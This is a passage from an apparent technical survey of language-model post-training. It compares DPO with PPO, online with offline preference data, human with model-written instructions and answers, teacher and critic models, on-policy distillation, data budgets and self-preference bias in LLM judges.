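One simple explanation is that the PPO policies stayed closer to the starting model. After pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.01 and three passes over the data for DPO, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass for PPO. The two methods share an objective, so the larger $\beta$ should keep a policy closer to its reference. At 0.01, the log-ratios in the earlier example would have to be ten times as far apart to produce the same margin. Tuning each method separately makes the practical comparison fair, but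 it also means the difference may not come from the algorithms themselves.

Training on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus ten hours for PPO's reward model. PPO lets a developer improve the reward model separately, but this helped less than might be expected. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly by improving mathematics. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8 but lowered the policy's average to 61.6.

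### Why fresh answers might help

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, in an idealised setting, DPO does not change the probability of an excellent answer that never appears in the stored pairs. A method that samples from the current policy can find and reinforce such an answer, and can also catch bad answers that the policy has only recently started to give.

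*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) quantifies the difference. For a learner that uses only samples from the starting policy, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times the data or more. With on-policy DPO, each round of training improves the answers available for the next, and the paper proves an exponential advantage when the batches are large enough.

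Online training's advantage is puzzling because sampling adds no new information about what people want. The reward model was trained on the same stored pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training should produce equally good policies under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. They think online training wins in practice because judging is often simpler than writing. A reward model can learn to recognise a good summary from fewer examples than a policy needs to learn to write one, and training the policy then only requires searching among behaviours that the reward model scores highly. They found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered, but they couldn't rule those out.

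An earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues fits this account. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), their offline policies were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, while their online policies wrote better answers.

In the clearest test, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta kept the DPO loss and changed only how often they updated the model that wrote the answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In the other versions, they regularly replaced the model that wrote the answers with the current policy. They trained separate policies for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them.

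| Training | Mathematics (Math500, % correct) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2, % win rate, GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new answers from the current policy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Online DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it on this chat test, though GRPO did better on another. Fresh answers therefore seem to matter more than the choice between these two losses, and they may also explain more of PPO's lead over DPO than the loss does. The answers don't have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, training reached 58.9% when the model that generates the answers was replaced only every 100 updates, although training for chat was too unstable at that interval.

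The chat gains are overstated. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the policies' answers grew longer during training, although AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also cut the model's mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### The quality of the chosen answer

Fresh answers help little if none of them is good. Pan and colleagues tested how much the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair each matter, using an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had only been through SFT. They collected five answers to each UltraFeedback instruction and ranked them with a reward model. When they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the chosen one from low quality to the best available, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they instead kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the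 win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

A bigger gap between the two answers helped little in itself. With identical chosen answers, widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

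Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, which the derivation assumes are independent. DPO favours answers that are more common among the chosen than the rejected. If an answer is almost never chosen, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to zero whether the answer is common or very common among the rejected, so changing the mix of bad answers often makes little difference.

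Much of DPO's benefit may come from imitating the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues ran a version of DPO that always used the best answers as the chosen ones and the current policy's answers as the rejected ones. Its win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the best answers alone.

Ivison and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite. They split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. Average scores were 57.3 for answers from strong models, 58.1 for middling ones and 57.5 for weak ones, so they argued that which answer is preferred matters more than how good the answers are. But in these splits the rejected answers improved along with the chosen ones, and telling two good answers apart is probably harder. The two studies also used different measures. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect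 on AlpacaEval 2, while going from low-quality to the best chosen answers added only about a point in mathematics and in following exact instructions.

If Pan and colleagues are right about chat, UltraFeedback's lead over HH may be due more to the source of its answers than to the source of its labels. Many of UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from GPT-4 and other strong models, while HH's came mostly from Anthropic's 2022 models.

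For the same reason, a model's own answers can be the wrong ones to train on. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's stored answers or the model's own. One reward model labelled both sets. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 from its own answers and 3.1 from the stored ones. Zephyr 7B, which had only been through SFT, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the stored ones. The small Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own answers and barely changed with the stored ones. Zephyr did best when trained on stored answers first and its own second, reaching 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for two rounds of stored answers. The underlying limit, described in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that online preference training can only rank what the model already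 produces, so good behaviour that it rarely shows stays rare.

Mixing the two sources can also work. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the policy itself. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement.

Developers still use offline DPO despite these results. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes sampling four answers per prompt from the SFT model and scoring them with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The developers use the best answer as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one, and drop any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This gives them on-policy answers at the start and some protection against length bias. But they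 don't replace the answers as the policy changes, and neither did Meta's researchers in the weakest of their DPO versions.

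## Who should write the instructions and the answers

If the quality of the chosen answers matters as much as Pan and colleagues found, a developer has to decide who should write them. Developers face the same choice earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, but by 2024 models could write both the instructions and the answers without any human examples.

### From staff writers to an empty prompt

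Databricks, a data software company, had its own staff write demonstrations for a model called Dolly 2.0. Willison (2023), in *Free Dolly*, reports that 5,000 employees helped produce 15,000 of them. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi acknowledges that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents another public dataset, for which crowdworkers around the world wrote both sides of the conversations.

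In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used far fewer demonstrations, fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, 200 were written by the researchers, and 50 came from an academic collection. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the resulting model to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 model-written demonstrations, and found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use, which they call the superficial alignment hypothesis.

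The test favored LIMA, because members of the team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had already tried to use almost no human-written data. They wrote 175 example tasks and repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3, as examples for writing new ones. GPT-3 then wrote any input the task needed, followed by the answer. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because inputs written first tended to fit one label. In a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, those inputs were usually correct sentences. The researchers discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones and kept 52,445.

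One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples by hand. GPT-3 described a valid task in 92% of them but gave an acceptable answer in only 58%. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't know when to stop. Flawed demonstrations can fix these problems because even wrong answers show the model what form an answer should take.

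*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations from a stronger OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and in a preliminary evaluation the resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) dropped the human examples. A chat model reads conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. If the prompt contains only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model predicts a plausible user message. The researchers collected these messages from Llama 3 Instruct and had the same model answer them. The 8-billion-parameter version produced 3 million demonstrations in 206 hours of GPU time.

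Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Magpie data alone outperformed models trained on earlier public datasets with SFT and then on UltraFeedback with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 it also beat Meta's official chat version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples. But Magpie may still depend indirectly on human writing. Xu and colleagues suspect that chat models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they were trained on. If so, Magpie recovers a rough copy of Meta's private instructions, including any that people wrote.

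### What imitation copies

Early successes like Alpaca led many people to expect that cheap imitations would soon match the best commercial models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

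The student models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Their knowledge did not improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions about topics on Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31.

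| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all kinds of topics | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Some of these changes may be due to format. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so it penalises chatty answers and favours a model trained to give short ones. But longer answers could be badly wrong too. When asked how actor-critic methods, which train a value function alongside the policy, improve on REINFORCE, the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had. But it also said that standard REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic at all.

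The SFT loss helps explain this, because it treats facts and phrasing alike. If ChatGPT's answer contains a date that the student never learned, the student can lower its loss by memorising that date or by becoming more likely to state *some* date, correct or not. Gudibande and colleagues cite this risk as a reason not to imitate a model that knows much more than the student. Copying style did have one benefit, because the students learned from ChatGPT to decline toxic requests. However, a teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its answers.

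Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an "unwieldy amount of imitation data". Developers have since produced that much. Lambert puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of model-written reasoning, at roughly 10 billion. OpenThoughts 3 is thus more than 60 times the size of the largest set in the 2023 experiments. The finding therefore describes what small, broad datasets did for weak base models, not a general limit on what a student model can learn from a teacher model.

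### Human questions, model answers

If models can write both the instructions and the answers, human-written instructions might no longer be worth collecting. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing human-written instructions with Magpie. They took a million conversations between people and chatbots, removed toxic ones and duplicates, and kept only each user's opening message. Open-weight models then wrote new answers to the remaining instructions, which numbered about 453,000.

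In the cleanest comparison, Ma and colleagues had the same model answer both the human instructions and the Magpie ones. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on an equal number of demonstrations from each set and tested both versions on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Demonstrations | Magpie instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
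| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Models trained on human-written instructions scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher on MT-Bench than those trained on synthetic instructions. When the researchers sampled several answers from the same trained model, its average score typically varied by about 0.1, so sampling variation alone doesn't explain the leads. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and no people graded the answers. The 0.1 figure also doesn't measure how much the result would change with other questions or another training run.

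To match the number of examples in the Magpie data, Ma and colleagues also used a model to score their own examples and kept the top 11% for the Llama comparison and the top 44% for the Gemma one. The Magpie data may have been selected less strictly. This probably doesn't explain the Gemma result, since the full set of human instructions scored 6.40, well above Magpie's 5.82. However, the full set was more than twice as large as Magpie's.

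Ma and colleagues then trained four base models on their full Llama-answered dataset and compared them with models trained on the strongest Magpie set. The table shows the overall score, with the scores for the first question and the follow-up in brackets.

| Base model | Magpie instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 (6.86, 5.90) | 6.82 (7.54, 6.02) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 (7.23, 5.65) | 6.79 (7.39, 6.13) |
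| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.61 (6.33, 4.82) | 7.10 (7.67, 6.47) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 (7.16, 6.50) | 6.49 (7.50, 5.39) |

Three of the four models did better with human instructions. OLMo 2 did better with them only on the first question and scored more than a point lower on follow-ups. Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains conversations with several turns, while theirs has only opening messages. They treat the lead on first questions as sufficient proof, but people also ask chatbots follow-up questions. The two sets also differed in more than who wrote the instructions. The answers to the human instructions came from a 405-billion-parameter model and those to the Magpie instructions from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the human set was about 50% larger.

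The answers made a bigger difference than the instructions. The original conversations included answers from 25 chatbots of 2023. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the best of those answers gave a score of 4.15, compared with 6.82 when it was fine-tuned on new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. Replacing the old answers with new ones therefore raised the score by about 2.7 points, roughly four times the gain from replacing Magpie's instructions with human ones.

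It is less clear why human instructions help. Ma and colleagues argue that even the instructions in Dolly and OpenAssistant only simulate what users want, because their writers had to imagine a need, whereas people talking to a chatbot already have one. Ma and colleagues didn't test which property of real messages matters, such as variety, difficulty or untidiness.

They also translated the instructions into Japanese and had models answer in Japanese. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on these instructions and answers taught it to follow Japanese instructions, and the model did well at creative writing and role-play. Answers to questions about Japanese history or social manners improved clearly only in a version that had first been further pretrained on Japanese text. This fits the earlier finding that a modest number of demonstrations changes how a model answers more than what it knows.

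### Teacher or critic?

A strong model can write the answers, or it can judge answers that the student writes. Google's experiment did not show which works better. Sharma, Keh and colleagues compared the two uses directly in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a model that writes demonstrations a teacher and one that labels preference pairs a critic.

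Their instructions came from ShareGPT, a site where users posted ChatGPT conversations, and the usual answers came from GPT-3.5. The researchers first checked how much SFT data a student needs. LLaMA 7B improved quickly at first, but training on all the instructions was barely better than training on 10%. For RLAIF they therefore used 10% for SFT and kept 90% for feedback. They paired a teacher's answer with a student's answer for each feedback instruction, had the critic choose between them, and trained the student on those choices with DPO.

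With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, RLAIF often raised the student's win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, though LLaMA 7B gained much less. But SFT alone, using GPT-4's answers to all the instructions, matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 served as both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. The results with Claude followed the same pattern.

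Most of RLAIF's apparent gain had therefore come from using a stronger model for feedback than for demonstrations. The students were first trained with GPT-4 in the feedback stage, which compensated for the weaker model's demonstrations. The result is more striking because the evaluation favoured RLAIF. GPT-4 was the critic in training and also judged the final win rates, using the same prompt, so the RLAIF students had already been trained on the judge's preferences.

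Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which a policy picks one action and receives a reward. There are 100 actions, ranked by quality. The teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another starts from the student and learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, all correctly labeled. The second policy improves but is still much worse than the first, because the student's pairs rarely include an excellent action to learn from.

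The exact solution from the first section shows how strong this limit is. Suppose the student gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, and that answer earns a reward 0.5 higher than its usual answers do. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation multiplies the odds of the excellent answer by $e^{5}$, or about 148, but it still appears only 1.5% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would raise this rate further, but would also magnify the effect of the reward model's mistakes. Training the student to imitate a teacher that often gives such answers avoids the problem.

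Weak samples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the base model mattered far more than the source of the answers when Sharma and colleagues varied both. LLaMA 7B had a win rate of 47.6% after training on pairs containing answers from the stronger Mistral 7B, compared with 45.0% after training on pairs containing its own. Mistral's win rate was 68.5% with LLaMA's pairs and 71.1% with its own.

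The experiment also used a weak form of RLAIF that relied on one fixed set of pairs. Meta's later experiments produced much larger gains when the current policy kept generating new answers. A critic may still help when no stronger teacher exists, since a student that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it.

Sharma and colleagues advise against concluding that developers should also replace human preference labels with human demonstrations, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them. A paid writer may lack the knowledge or incentive to write a detailed answer but still prefer one when they see it. Human preferences can therefore favor better answers than the same people would write. For a language model, comparing can take more work than writing, because a critic has to read both answers while a teacher only has to write one.

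### When a stronger teacher is worse

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher, despite what the results with GPT-4 suggest. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five small base models on each set of answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

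On a second set of instructions, GPT-4 came last among the seven teachers. Its 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7% on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT models, compared with 14.9% for Gemma 2 9B's student and 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B's. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers lowered its student's scores. Length can't easily explain the whole gap, because on the score that corrects for it, GPT-4's student still got only 6.6%, compared with 19.2% for Qwen's.

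Their main explanation is compatibility. A good university textbook may be of little use to a primary school pupil, and answers that a small model finds very improbable may be hard for it to learn from. They measure this with the average loss $L$ that the untrained student assigns to the teacher's answers, and combine it with the answers' average reward $r$:

$$\text{compatibility-adjusted reward} = \frac{r}{1 + \lambda L}$$

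With $\lambda = 3$, the value they used, a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.8 scores 2.9. A teacher with a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.6 scores 3.2, so it is the better choice.

The evidence for this formula is modest. Its ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual results, where 1 would be perfect, but the best of three reward models reached 0.87 without adjustment. The experiments also covered only general instructions, so a larger teacher may well be better for mathematics or complex reasoning. Still, the best teacher seems to depend on the student. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 405B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for English but a worse one for Japanese.

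### Grading the student's own words

Even with a well-matched teacher, SFT trains the student to predict each token from text the teacher wrote, while in use the student continues from its own text. One odd token can lead it into a context that no demonstration covered, where another mistake is more likely. Lambert explains that in a simplified theory of imitation, these errors can grow with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error. He treats this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

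On-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) helped to introduce, closes the gap by letting the student write. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

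where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Developers can run this with ordinary reinforcement learning software by giving each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes a wrong digit that it gave a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.05. The advantage is −2.30, so training makes the digit less likely. If the student gave a token 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.10. The formula has the same form as InstructGPT's KL penalty, which kept the policy close to the SFT model. Here a stronger model replaces the SFT model, so the term moves the student towards better outputs.

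The teacher in this method provides probabilities instead of writing a model answer or choosing a preferred one. Unlike a preference label, these probabilities show where an answer went wrong. However, the developer needs access to them, which many providers of commercial models don't give, and the teacher and the model being trained usually have to divide text into the same tokens.

Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with such methods. Some developers train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and code, and use them all as teachers for one final model. Others use no stronger teacher. For its Composer 2.5 coding model, Cursor had a judge insert a hint where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model to make the choices it would have made with the hint. Researchers are still working out when the approach fails, judging by the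 titles of *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026).

### Answering has been easier to replace

In 2022, models were better at writing instructions than at answering them. GPT-3 could describe a valid task nine times out of ten but gave acceptable answers little more than half the time. Model-written answers have since improved so much that Lambert sees a role for human writers mainly in the hardest reasoning problems. No experiment described here had experts and a current model answer the same instructions, so this judgment rests mostly on what developers now do. Updating the answers in Ma and colleagues' data did produce a large gain, which at least shows how fast model-written answers have improved.

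Human-written instructions still gave better results than model-written ones when everything else was nearly equal, although the evidence is one small test judged by GPT-4. A plausible reason is that a model can write better answers than most people because it can draw on more knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't show what people will want to ask. The messages Ma and colleagues used came from people who wanted something from a chatbot, not from paid annotators.

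## What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use similar numbers of examples, although a human example can cost a hundred times as much. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared the two at equal budgets instead. They trained three pretrained models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs its budget bought, then DPO on the same pairs.

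Budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, with an extra level of $13,000 for human data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged each trained model's outputs on 2,048 test prompts against the answers people had preferred in the HH or TL;DR datasets. The researchers ran every configuration twice with different samples, and the curves had the same shape both times.

### The price of a preference

The human price of $1.30 comes from an Anthropic project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations. That is about $1.54 per conversation, or $1.33 for each of the roughly 45,000 examples in the public release.

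This is only a rough guide to what a preference pair costs. A conversation could include several comparisons, so each comparison may have cost well under a dollar. The examples in HelpSteer3, the main human dataset for helpfulness, are about six times as long as HH's, so they probably take longer to judge. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised their total cost at least tenfold. The researchers' prices for both human and synthetic data leave out engineering.

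Labels for existing answers can be much cheaper. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid $1,000 for 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings, or about 17 cents per judgment. At that price, 10,000 labels would cost about $1,700 instead of $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the uncertainty about price is wider than that range.

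For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the conversations and posts in the voices of randomly chosen personas, along with two versions of each final answer or summary. Qwen3 32B compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. The costs below use prices that the cloud company Groq listed in July 2026.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
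|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging each pair 32 times | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Usable pairs | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

A budget of $100 buys 76 human helpfulness pairs, or about 9,800 synthetic ones judged with 32 votes each. Nearly all the money for the synthetic pairs went on judging. A single helpfulness verdict matched the majority 92% of the time on average, so using one vote would have changed about 8% of the labels and cut the price to about $0.0005 per pair.

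### Quick gains and a low ceiling

With synthetic data, helpfulness results came close to their best at $200 to $400, and most of the improvement in summaries came with the first $100. Spending more helped little and sometimes made results worse. Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

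The ceiling probably exists because one small model wrote everything. It tended to reuse a few stock phrasings whatever the persona, and the researchers' filters removed about half of its raw output. Buying more pairs therefore added less and less variety.

With up to $1,000 of human data from HelpSteer3, the models stayed close to their untrained baselines. With $13,000 of it (10,000 examples), Llama and Qwen did better than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

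Human summary data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, got worse before it got better:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

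Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. The training settings may also have put small human datasets at a disadvantage. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so 76 examples produced only about ten updates in each training stage. The 10,000 human examples produced 1,250 updates, and $200 of synthetic helpfulness data produced about 2,450.

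Models trained on TL;DR data wrote 213 tokens on average, far more than the summaries in that data, so many of them probably hadn't learned when to stop. LIMA became a capable assistant after training on only 1,000 demonstrations, although it was a much larger model. More passes over the small human datasets might have improved their results.

Price can't explain the whole gap in summarisation, because $100 bought only about 5,200 synthetic pairs and the human datasets eventually grew to twice that size. Each synthetic pair seems to have been more useful on average, which may be due to the summaries rather than the labels. A recent model wrote the synthetic summaries, while the TL;DR summaries came from Reddit users and OpenAI's 2020 models. When Google kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels, people liked the resulting policies equally well.

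Datasets of human preferences also differ greatly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers from Reddit scores that people prefer one comment to another on the same post if it has a higher score despite being written later and having less time to collect votes. Training on SHP left all three models below their untrained baselines, even though the researchers had limited the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs in which one score was more than double the other, and taken one pair per post.

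Reddit scores depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and SFT on the winning comments trains a model to write like a forum user. Not all votes are such a poor signal, since Ivison and colleagues got a small gain from StackExchange votes. HH did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH. This result is less certain because an appendix contradicts the main text and says HH was not used for training.

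### Mixing by the dollar

A developer might hope to combine cheap synthetic data with better human data. If a share $\alpha$ of the budget goes to human data, the ratio of human to synthetic examples is

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where $c$ is the price of one example. For helpfulness, equal numbers require spending 99.2% of the budget on human data. An even split of $13,000 would pay for 637,000 synthetic pairs, about six times as many as the researchers had. They therefore tested only splits from 95% to 99%:

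| Share spent on human data | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic pairs per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 6.7 |
| 98% | 9,800 | 25,500 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 1.3 |

For nearly every model and task, training on a mixture gave worse results than training on the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summaries won 52–56% of comparisons after mixed training, below its best single-source result. The mixed-data models wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training. They may have learned the brevity of the Reddit summaries and lost some of the synthetic ones' coverage.

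These results don't rule out small, targeted additions of human data. Every mixture contained at least 9,500 human examples, and the researchers did not select them to cover cases the judge model gets wrong. A developer could start with $400 of synthetic data and spend another $650 on 500 human labels for the kinds of question where the judge is weakest. OpenAI used about that many labels to refine the judge for its rule-based rewards.

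Other projects have tried to direct human effort this way. *RLTHF* (2025) concentrates human labeling on pairs that are hard for a model to label, which are often the most useful for training. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* describes a system that decides whether a person or a model should label each pair.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how well different labelling methods reproduced a set of human-verified labels. A model alone agreed with 75% of the labels in one group of pairs and 63% in another, while people alone agreed with 81% and 76%. A model guided by people reached 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved examples raised this to 93% and 84%. These results suggest that people and models can correct each other's mistakes when they work on the same pair, which they can't do when separately labelled pairs are pooled. However, more accurate labels don't guarantee a better policy.

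### Does the judge favour model-made data?

The most serious objection to the results of the budget experiment is that all the win rates came from a judge model, which might give higher scores to text written in the style of other models. Two known biases could be involved.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles, then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. If GPT-4's summaries are better than GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, then without bias GPT-4 should choose its own summary 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 should choose its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The actual rates added up to more than 100%. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when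 the alternative was written by a person.

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations using questions with checkable answers. On mathematics problems where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

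Even the 86% may not show favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being better than the correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers 43%, so only the 19-point difference can count as self-preference.

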